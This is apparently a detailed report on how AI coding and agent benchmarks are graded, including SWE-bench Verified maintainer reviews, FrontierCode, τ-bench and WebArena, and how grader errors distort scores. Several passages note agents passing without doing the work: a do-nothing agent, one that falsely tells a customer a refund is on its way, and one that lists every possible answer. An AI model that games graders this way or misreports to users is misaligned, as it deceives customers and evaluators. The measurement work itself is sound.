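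One group of researchers would lower the scores of leading agents on SWE-bench Verified by about 15 points, and another would raise them by up to 12. The two corrections may largely cancel out on average, but not for every agent. The five leading agents in *SWE-ABS* were within 2.4 points of each other on the original tests. Among the top four, the stronger tests lowered one agent's score by 12.0 points and another's by 16.6, so the grader's errors differed between agents by 4.6 points, more than the agents' original scores did.

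## Patches that pass the tests but fail a maintainer's review

A project might reject a patch that fixes a bug, for example because the patch ignores the project's conventions or duplicates existing code. Maintainers look for such problems when they review a change, but unit tests check only how the code behaves. In March 2026 METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers' reviews and tests give different results. METR asked maintainers to review patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified.

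### How METR ran the study

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

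The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far it had progressed towards being mergeable. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They reviewed several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

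Two of METR's choices favored the agents. It removed leftover debugging files from the patches, and it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because the agents had no instructions to write proper ones.

The study followed a smaller one from 2025, in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks and compared their judgments with the test results. The two studies can't be compared directly because the human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average in the earlier study and about 17 in the maintainer study.

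### The human baseline

Reviewers disagree about what is good enough, so some rejections reflect the reviewer more than the patch. To measure this, METR also had the maintainers review the original human patches for 47 of the tasks. The projects had already merged all 47 patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejected patches were probably close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

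METR then expressed each model's result as a share of the human one:

adjusted acceptance rate = share accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

On average, the raw acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate, and the adjusted rate was 24.2 points below it. These gaps imply that about 58% of all attempts passed the tests and about 23% also won a maintainer's approval, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. After the adjustment, about four in ten passing AI patches would still not be merged, which METR summarizes as "roughly half".

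The adjustment is a special case of the earlier formula for a grader's errors. It assumes that the maintainers, as graders, accept 68% of mergeable patches and no unmergeable ones. The second assumption favors the agents. If maintainers accepted 10% of unmergeable patches, the mergeable share of the passing AI patches would be 51% instead of 58%.

The 68% baseline is also uncertain. It comes from a sample of 47, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points in each direction, which METR's confidence intervals don't include. With a baseline of 55% the adjusted gap would be about 16 points, and with 81% about 30. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, which are part of the code they maintain. If that made them more willing to accept those patches, the true baseline is lower than 68% and the adjusted gap is too large. None of these corrections is big enough to remove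 the gap.

### Why the maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections by main reason. Some patches did not fix the issue or contained bugs, some broke other code in the project, and some worked but were poorly written, for instance because they were too long or ignored the project's standards.

Better tests could catch patches that don't fix the issue or that break something else, which are the kind of false passes that *UTBoost* and *SWE-ABS* looked for. A patch rejected for code quality may work as the tests indicated, and adding more tests would not make it mergeable.

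The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches did not fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. The acceptance rate doesn't measure that progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly by writing better code. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

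METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to complete a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
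| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 ranks second by test results, but when ranked by maintainers' decisions it ties for last with a model that passed the tests half as often. The exact horizons are uncertain because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond it. METR considers the large difference in level the only robust finding here.

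### Objections to the result

METR assumed that a maintainer would reject every patch that failed the tests. If good patches sometimes fail the tests, this makes the acceptance rate too low. METR defended the assumption partly by noting that people had screened the benchmark for unfair tests, but OpenAI's audit, published the month before, had shown how much that screening missed. METR also cited the maintainers' reviews of the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue, or 3.7%.

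METR's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found overly narrow tests in more than a third of the tasks it examined, but OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR's failures included those of much weaker models, which more often fail because their code is wrong, and its sample left out Django, the benchmark's largest source of tasks. The maintainers also applied a higher standard than correctness. They accepted only 39% of the patches that passed the tests, so if they would accept one failing patch in 27, perhaps one in ten failing patches works.

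The check is also too small to show whether the assumption holds. METR did not choose the 31 patches at random, and even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. A rate of 3.7% hardly changes the results, but a rate of 19% would shrink the adjusted gap from 24 points to about 12. The comparison of 39% with 68% does not depend on the assumption, because it involves only patches that passed.

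A more basic objection is that the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Human developers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it, and the 47 human patches were the final, merged versions. An agent might well fix a style problem once a reviewer pointed it out. METR accepts this and says that better prompting could probably solve many of the problems. Its result therefore describes first drafts and does not show the limit of what the models can do. First drafts are still the relevant measure for someone deciding how much review time an agent will need.

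The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that normally run tests and flag style errors on every pull request, because METR could not keep the checks running on old versions of the code. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a test-based grader, but a style checker might have helped a patch's author fix some faults before a person saw them. It might also have revealed faults that the maintainers missed, so the direction of this bias is unclear.

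The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer reviewing patches, so the pytest figure may reflect the project's standards or that reviewer's own strictness. The gap is in the same direction for all three projects, but an average over three projects, one benchmark and one scaffold is a weak basis for predicting the gap elsewhere.

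The models are also old now. The share of passing patches that maintainers would reject may differ for current models, particularly since code quality was already improving between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some evidence suggests that newer models still fall short of professional standards on other kinds of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organization's standard for an employee.

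METR also tested whether the gap is growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant only at the 10% level. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap appeared to narrow. METR calls the evidence for a growing gap weak, and it comes from only five models.

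Even if the gap is really widening, that would not mean that passing patches are getting worse. If maintainers always rejected 42% of passing patches, a model that passes 32% of the tasks would have a gap of 13 points, and one that passes 66% would have a gap of 28. The oldest and newest models in the study have roughly these pass rates, so a constant rejection rate would produce a widening at least as large as the one METR observed.

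### FrontierCode: writing the maintainer's standard down in advance

Paying maintainers to review every patch from every new model would be slow and expensive. The coding company Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, instead asks maintainers to write down in advance what they would require of a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of Cognition's benchmark, released in June 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

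Each task has a rubric, a list of separate criteria. Some criteria are blockers, meaning faults for which the maintainer would refuse to merge the patch. The others cover matters such as readability that would not necessarily stop a merge. FrontierCode checks them in several ways:

- Tests check that the patch solves the problem. If a correct patch uses different names or wording from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests or the code so that the tests can run.
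- The agent has to write tests too, and these must fail on the original code. A test that passes before the bug is fixed has not detected the bug.
- Scope checks limit which files the agent may change and how much code it may add.
- Shell commands run the project's own build and style checks.
- A judge model reads the patch and grades qualities that are hard to test, such as whether it follows the project's conventions.

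A patch passes if it clears every blocker. A passing patch's score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets, and a failing patch scores zero. If half of an agent's patches pass and each of those meets 80% of the rubric by weight, the agent's pass rate is 50% but its score is 40%. Cognition's headline figure is the score, so it can't be read as the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. The pass rate is at least as high as the score.

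One task shows how this differs from a test pass rate. The agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 regularly used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero even though the program's output is correct.

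To test the rubrics, each task's author tries to get a bad solution past the grader, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the grader rejects it. Reviewers at Cognition check the result. Lu and colleagues say this gives an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, but elsewhere they apply the same 81% to all misclassifications and to "other leading benchmarks", so it is unclear what the figure measures. They do not report a trial like METR's, in which maintainers review finished patches without knowing the grader's verdict. Such a trial would show whether the written criteria predict real decisions. The 68% baseline suggests that predicting them would be difficult, since maintainers often disagree with decisions their own projects have made.

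Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, keeps the method but has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighboring part, the agent should fix both.

Lu and colleagues deliberately test for unstated requirements, which OpenAI objected to in SWE-bench Pro. The difference is whether a competent developer could work out the requirement from the code. A developer could find a second copy of a bug, for example, but not the name of a function that doesn't exist yet. Some cases will be borderline, and outsiders can't check how the rubrics handle them because Lu and colleagues keep the tasks private to prevent contamination.

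FrontierCode's standard also appears to be higher than the one the projects applied. In 80% of the new version's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's reviews had found errors in that change. Some human patches that maintainers merged might therefore fail FrontierCode.

Cognition published scores for eight models on both the previous version, 1.1, and the new one. These are five of them:

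| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

All eight models score lower on the new version, but by very different amounts, and SWE-2 drops from third to sixth. The tasks and the criteria changed together, so we can't tell from the figures how much of each drop comes from stricter grading.

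Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November with 49.1%. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The models ran at different effort settings, which control how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Fable 5.2 ran at its second-highest setting because the highest scored lower and cost more, at $44.70 per task. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which nearly matches GPT-6.2 Astra on the benchmark, according to Rojas (2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

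Cognition reports each model's score at its best-scoring effort setting. In the first version, it averaged five runs at each setting, which reduces the effect of chance, but picking the highest average can still inflate the score through luck, and this advantage is larger for models with more settings. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives zero to any run flagged for looking up the solution online, so the score, unlike an ordinary test pass rate, depends partly on how the agent reached its answer.

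### Research results that the original authors rejected

Expert acceptance can also be the standard where no test suite exists. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a rejection rate, but the results show that agents can complete all the technical steps of a project without producing a result that experts accept. A score based only on whether the code ran would not have reflected this.

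## Comparing database states in τ-bench and τ²-bench

A customer-service agent leaves only a conversation and any changes it made to the company's records. τ-bench (Yao et al.) grades the records, using a script that compares the database at the end of the conversation with the database that the right actions would have produced. The result can be wrong, usually because of a problem outside the comparison itself, such as a mistake in the stored solution or a conversation that ends without triggering the script.

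### How the comparison works

The benchmark has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing the databases. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The tools enforce only part of the policy. For example, the baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership level and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

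In one shop task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one of these, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The stored solution is a single action, returning the bottle, together with the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Grading takes four steps:

1. When the conversation ends, the script keeps the database as the agent left it.
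2. The script restores the starting database and carries out the stored actions, called the reference actions.
3. It compares the two databases. The first mark, r₁, is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are not.
4. It searches the agent's messages for the required figures. The second mark, r₂, is 1 if they all appear, or if the task doesn't require any.

reward = r₁ × r₂

The agent may look up any information and phrase its replies in any way, but every task must have exactly one correct final database state. If the simulated customer's instructions don't specify a preferred card, the customer may name a different one on each run, and a correct agent will sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations with GPT-4 Turbo and rewrote the instructions until they saw no ambiguity. When they read 40 failed GPT-4o attempts at the shop tasks, they still traced four to typos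 or ambiguities in the instructions, which they then fixed.

An agent can also pass under this rule despite serving the customer poorly. Shop policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before making a return, but an agent that skips this step produces the same final database as one that follows it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 might be necessary but not sufficient for success.

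### Passing a task by doing nothing

Some simulated customers ask for things that the policy forbids. In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. The reference actions therefore leave the database unchanged, and the task has no required text. An agent that immediately returns an empty response also leaves the database unchanged, so it gets 1 on both marks and passes without reading the policy or the booking. An agent that falsely told the customer that the refund was on its way would also pass.

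Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses succeeds on 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and on 6% of the shop tasks. The best agent in the original paper, which used GPT-4o, scored 35.2% on the airline tasks. The empty response gives the same result on every run, so its airline pass^k is also 38%, however many attempts must succeed. Their second trivial agent, which outputs all the data and so includes any required text, scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks.

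The do-nothing agent and GPT-4o differ by 2.8 points, which is less than two tasks, so their order matters little. An agent with no ability at all can score 38% on the airline tasks, which makes 38% a better baseline than zero. The 19 tasks that the do-nothing agent passes still measure something, because an agent that scores below 38% must have failed some of them, most likely by changing a record it should have left alone.

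Comparing databases is a better way to catch such changes than asking a judge model to read the transcript, which often misses them. Companies that run live agents often use a judge because they have no stored solution for each conversation. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 attempts on the shop and airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and graded them both ways. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2% of attempts. In 11 attempts, a small sample, the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed at least 10 of these, even when it had the policy document, and a stronger judge passed six. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred.

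### Phone support in τ²-bench

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shop and the airline and adds technical support for a phone company. In the phone domain, the customer has tools as well. The agent can enable roaming on a line, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone, so the agent has to explain what to do.

A program builds each phone task by breaking something, for example by switching airplane mode on, and stores the actions that repair it. The grader tests conditions in the final state, such as whether the phone has service, instead of comparing the result with a stored database. Barres and colleagues used a program to check that the conditions hold after all the repairs and that the task remains unsolved until the last one, so an agent that does nothing should fail. The program that builds the tasks can combine faults into 2,285 tasks, and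 the benchmark uses 114 of them.

Simulated customers also make mistakes. Annotators read 100 airline conversations and found that in 13 the simulated customer had made the task impossible, for example by asking for something that contradicted its instructions. The rate was 12% in retail conversations and 6% in phone support, where the customer's tools and the state of the phone limit what it can make up. In these cases the agent is not at fault, but the final database is wrong, so re-grading the attempt won't reveal the problem. A flawless agent would have scored about 87% on those airline conversations. The simulated customer was GPT-4.1, and a newer model might make fewer of these errors.

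### Repeated runs and small samples

When Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024, their GPT-4o agent solved 61.2% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the average chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. On many tasks, the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

Single-attempt scores have since risen so high that parts of the benchmark can measure little further improvement. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the phone tasks in June 2025, while LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a score of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. At that success rate, pass^4 must be at least 97%, so repeated runs would add little information. AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a Stanford database of evaluation results, marks the whole benchmark as saturated.

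On harder tasks with the same kind of grading, success rates still fall sharply when every repeated attempt must succeed. On Thinkingbox-Bench, the set of office tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi K3 succeeds on 57.4% of single attempts but has a pass^20 of only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5's single-attempt rate is nine points higher, and its drop to pass^20 is about half as large.

Pass^k differs from consistency, which also gives an agent credit for failing a task every time. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public leaderboard from researchers at Princeton University, reports accuracy and consistency for 13 agents on the original airline tasks. In HAL's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, the least accurate agent, which succeeds 21.3% of the time, has the highest score for consistent outcomes, 0.72.

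The airline set is also very small. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of its score on 50 tasks is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071

or 7.1 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 14 points in each direction. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of benchmark implementations, reports a score of 58.0% for GPT-5 on the τ²-bench airline tasks with exactly this standard error. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 72%. The benchmark's own leaderboard gives GPT-5 62.5%, averaged over four runs, and the difference between the two figures is well within the margin.

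Two agents tested on separate sets of 50 tasks would have to be about 20 points apart before the gap was clearly more than chance. Testing both on the same tasks reduces the gap needed somewhat, because tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for the other. Running each task several times reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but the benchmark still contains only 50 of the requests that an airline might receive. A margin of error of three points would take more than 1,000 tasks.

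For this reason, ranking first on the airline tasks means little on its own. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, ranked GPT-5.1 first on November 20, 2026, with 80.0%, but the margin of error at that score is still 11 points. OpenRouter uses the tasks to compare companies that host the same model, and says that they are not meant to assess the models' capability.

### Attempts that the grader never scored

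Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built HAL, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, partly to eliminate common bugs by running every agent on shared infrastructure. They tested it with 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. In March 2026, HAL's page for *TAU-bench Airline* listed 26 results, 13 of them below 38%, the score an agent gets by doing nothing. OpenAI's o4-mini appeared twice at the same reasoning setting, scoring 56% in one scaffold and 18% in another.

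In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) traced much of the accuracy gap between two HAL scaffolds to attempts that the grader had never examined. HAL had run nine models in both scaffolds: Tool-Calling, written for τ-bench, and the Generalist, designed to work on many benchmarks. On the 41 airline tasks whose reference actions read or change the database, the Generalist's published accuracy was 13 points lower, and it trailed for eight of the nine models. From the leaderboard alone, readers would have concluded that using a general-purpose scaffold greatly reduces accuracy.

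τ-bench runs its grading script only when a conversation formally ends. Either the agent uses a closing tool, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist often did neither. It worked through its own loop, sent the customer one closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually didn't answer that message with the stop marker, and no further step followed. The script never compared the databases, and the attempt went into the records with a reward of 0, exactly like a failure.

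The script ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51% of the Generalist's. The Generalist's unscored attempts stopped after a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so running out of steps does not explain why they stopped.

Liu graded the missing attempts without rerunning any agent, by replaying each agent's actions in the τ-bench environment and applying the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, while Tool-Calling's results barely changed, so the two agents, which had been 13 points apart, tied.

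| Model | Tool-Calling, re-graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all attempts graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
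| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The Generalist gains 7 to 20 points in every row. It still trails for seven models, but four of those gaps are only one or two points, far too small to interpret with 40 to 82 attempts per row. Across the 27 runs, grading every attempt reverses 48 of the 351 pairwise comparisons.

Much of the gain from re-grading comes from the same rule that lets a do-nothing agent pass. On some of the 41 tasks, the reference actions only read the database, so an agent that leaves the database unchanged passes even if it gave the customer a wrong answer or gave up halfway. The per-model results imply that re-grading added about 77 passes, only 23 of them on tasks that required a change to the database. Accuracy on those tasks rose from 0.28 to 0.33. In all 23 cases the agent had made the required change itself, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

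The other 54 or so passes are weaker evidence that the agents did the work. They still belong in the comparison because the script had graded Tool-Calling's attempts on the same tasks by the same rule. The correction therefore shows that the two scaffolds score about the same on this benchmark, but it is weaker evidence of how many customers the Generalist helped. The scaffolds also differ in other ways. For example, Tool-Calling has the airline's policy in its prompt, while the Generalist has to open a file to read it.

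As a check, Liu reran the grader at the recorded end of all 1,951 scored attempts and reproduced every stored reward. Liu had to correct the first version of the audit, published in September 2026, because its simpler rule for identifying graded attempts missed 73 of the Generalist's.

That mistake came from another error in HAL's data. τ-bench keeps a list of every action in its environment, and the grading script adds the reference actions to that list by running them in the same environment. HAL published the list as the agent's actions. Liu found reference actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records, usually at the end but sometimes in the middle. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record shows the complete correct solution. These trajectories could easily mislead anyone who reads them to find out why an agent passed.

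HAL's reported costs were also unreliable, because its logs recorded some model calls at two levels and the total included both. The reported usage was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. The leaderboard listed one Claude Opus 4.1 run at $149.98, but it had cost $74.99. Because the errors varied between runs, they also distort comparisons of agents' accuracy relative to cost.

Liu reported all three problems on September 3, 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced them and added notes dated October 5 to the leaderboard. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that is not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. By November 3 the maintainers had not changed the scores, costs or archived records, so any data downloaded or figures copied before then are uncorrected.

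### Re-grading saved attempts on τ²-bench

After repairing a benchmark's grader, researchers can re-score saved attempts instead of running every agent again. τ²-bench has a command for this. Liu tested the command on public files and found that the new scores depended heavily on the versions of the grader and tasks used.

The clearest case involves banking tasks added after the original paper. Release 1.0.1 fixed errors in their grading, and the maintainers warned in the release notes that old and new scores were not comparable. In the attempts that Liu re-graded, no pass became a fail. Even so, the fixes reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise comparisons among the 17 leaderboard entries, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A reader who saw only the two rankings might have thought that the model had improved.

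Release 1.0.0 changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Its notes listed the fixes but included no warning that scores would change. Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved attempts by four agents, and 77 pass/fail verdicts changed, in both directions. The changes in the agents' scores ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped ranks.

The largest error came from the phone tasks. τ²-bench can run these in a solo mode, without a simulated customer, in which the agent also controls the customer's phone. The re-grading command detects this mode by checking for one particular agent name. Four saved files used a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the phone tools. Every replayed attempt to change a phone setting then returned a "not found" message. The command printed warnings but continued,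 and it graded the phone without the agent's changes.

The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. The command finished normally and printed the results as ordinary scores. Another file, recorded with the agent name that the command recognizes, kept its original score, which confirms where the fault lay. By November 3 the τ²-bench maintainers had not replied to Liu's report, and a fix from an outside contributor was still waiting for approval. Release 2.0.0 keeps its results on a separate leaderboard tab, with a warning not to compare them with older ones.

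Liu recommends printing, next to every score, the share of attempts that the grader examined. Readers who saw "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have known immediately that about half of the Generalist's attempts had not been graded. Liu also proposes that the re-grading command stop with an error when too many replayed tool calls give different results from the originals. The software already has the information needed for both checks.

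### Wrong reference solutions and corrected versions

Correct agents also fail the comparison when the stored solution is wrong. According to HAL, 24 of the original 50 airline tasks have known problems in their grading or specification. HAL's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that some stored solutions contain the wrong passenger details and others contradict the policy, for example by canceling a flight that the policy forbids canceling. An agent that follows the policy and refuses will fail such a task, while one that breaks the rule in the expected way will pass. The page also describes tasks that are impossible because the requested dates are in the past.

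An agent can also fail by finding a valid solution that the benchmark's designers didn't anticipate. Anthropic reports a case from τ²-bench in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy booking. The policy doesn't allow changes to such tickets, so the expected outcome was a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy did allow a cabin upgrade, so it upgraded the ticket and then changed the flights. The attempt failed because the resulting database didn't match the expected one. An airline might regard this as good service or as a loophole to close, but the agent didn't break the written policy it was given.

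Undeserved passes are harder to find than undeserved failures, because nobody complains about them. Zhang and colleagues looked for them before using τ²-bench's verdicts to assess their own automatically written graders. They built suites of right and wrong attempts from the reference solutions and tested whether each task's official grader could tell them apart. In 57 of the 146 tasks, the grader could not reject every wrong attempt, which left 89 tasks that they considered reliable. Although 39% of the tasks had this weakness, the rate of false passes could be lower, since real agents may seldom make the mistakes that the graders would miss.

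Several corrected versions now exist. HAL's clean version drops the 24 problematic airline tasks and keeps 26. This removes known errors but widens the 95% margin of error at a 50% success rate from 14 points to 19. τ²-bench keeps all 50 tasks and has revised the criteria for some of them. In March 2026, Barres announced τ³-Bench, which includes task fixes from outside contributors and new tests of voice agents and information lookup. An airline score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the release and the set of tasks.

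## Web and desktop tasks graded by scripts, judge models and experts

When an agent works in a browser or on a desktop, its result may be a message, a web page, a file or a changed setting. Comparing two databases can check only some of these, so benchmarks use several kinds of scripted check, or a judge model that looks at screenshots. Experts' grades of some of the same attempts show that answer-matching scripts often undercount successes, while judge models err in either direction.

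### What the scripts check

WebArena gives agents tasks on websites that the evaluator hosts, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a site for managing software projects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the number of tasks at 812. Depending on the task, a script checks one or more of three things:

- The answer. If the task asks a question, the script compares the agent's reply with a stored text.
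- The address. If the task is to find a page, the script compares the final web address with the expected one.
- The state of the site. A small program looks for the change that the task asked for, such as a new forum post or an item in a shopping cart.

The strict form of the answer check requires the reply to match the stored text exactly, while the loose form only requires the reply to include it. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, counts 45 tasks with the strict form and 176 with the loose one. The strict form can reject a correct reply that is worded differently. Zhu and colleagues warn that an agent can pass a loose check by listing every possible answer, and that the check may ignore a "not" in front of the right words.

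If the evaluator doesn't reset a site between attempts, an agent can pass a check on the site's state because an earlier run already made the required change. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports six such successes in its own experiments, and removing them changed one of its verdicts. It reports none among the 37 WebArena attempts audited.

OSWorld has 369 tasks on a virtual desktop computer. After each attempt, one function fetches evidence from the machine, such as a saved file or a program's settings, and another compares it with what the task requires. The agent can use any method that produces the required result.

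Scripts are harder to maintain for live websites, because a site's owner can change its pages, addresses and stock at any time. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection of tasks on real websites, and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated recorded solutions. Evaluators who use live sites therefore often have a judge model decide whether the agent succeeded, based on the task, the agent's actions and some screenshots.

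### Scripts, judges and experts on the same attempts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared scripts and judge models with human experts. It used 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models, working on 351 tasks from five benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena (which adds tasks that depend on images), AssistantBench (which uses live websites), and WorkArena and WorkArena++ (which use the business software ServiceNow). A team of six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and decided whether each attempt had succeeded. On a subset that two experts labeled, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

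Lù and colleagues then tested the benchmarks' scripts and 12 judge models on 1,106 of the trajectories. The scripts had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The most precise judge, GPT-4o with a text version of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. These percentages and the success rates imply the following counts.

| | Scripts | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts passed | 197 | 351 |
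| Correct passes | 165 | 245 |
| False passes | 32 | 106 |
| False fails | 130 | 50 |

The experts counted 295 successes. Recall and precision have the same numerator, the number of correct passes, so dividing one by the other shows how far a grader inflates or deflates the score:

reported successes / real successes = recall / precision

The scripts reported about two thirds as many successes as the experts did (0.559 / 0.838 = 0.67), while the judge reported about 19% more than the experts (0.831 / 0.698 = 1.19).

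The two graders made about the same number of mistakes, 162 for the scripts and 156 for the judge. The scripts accepted 56% of real successes and 4% of failures, while the judge accepted 83% and 13%. Youden's index, the difference between these two rates, is 0.52 for the scripts and 0.70 for the judge, so the judge was better at telling successes from failures. Its precision was lower, however, meaning that a larger share of its passes were wrong.

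The scripts' recall depended heavily on what they checked. On WorkArena, where they read the fields of ServiceNow records, they correctly marked 34 of 37 successes and counted no failures as successes. On WebArena, they correctly marked 64 of 119 successes. One WebArena task asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The script failed an agent that answered in a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, because it accepted only the name.

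WebArena's scores by agent show that these errors can also change a ranking:

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

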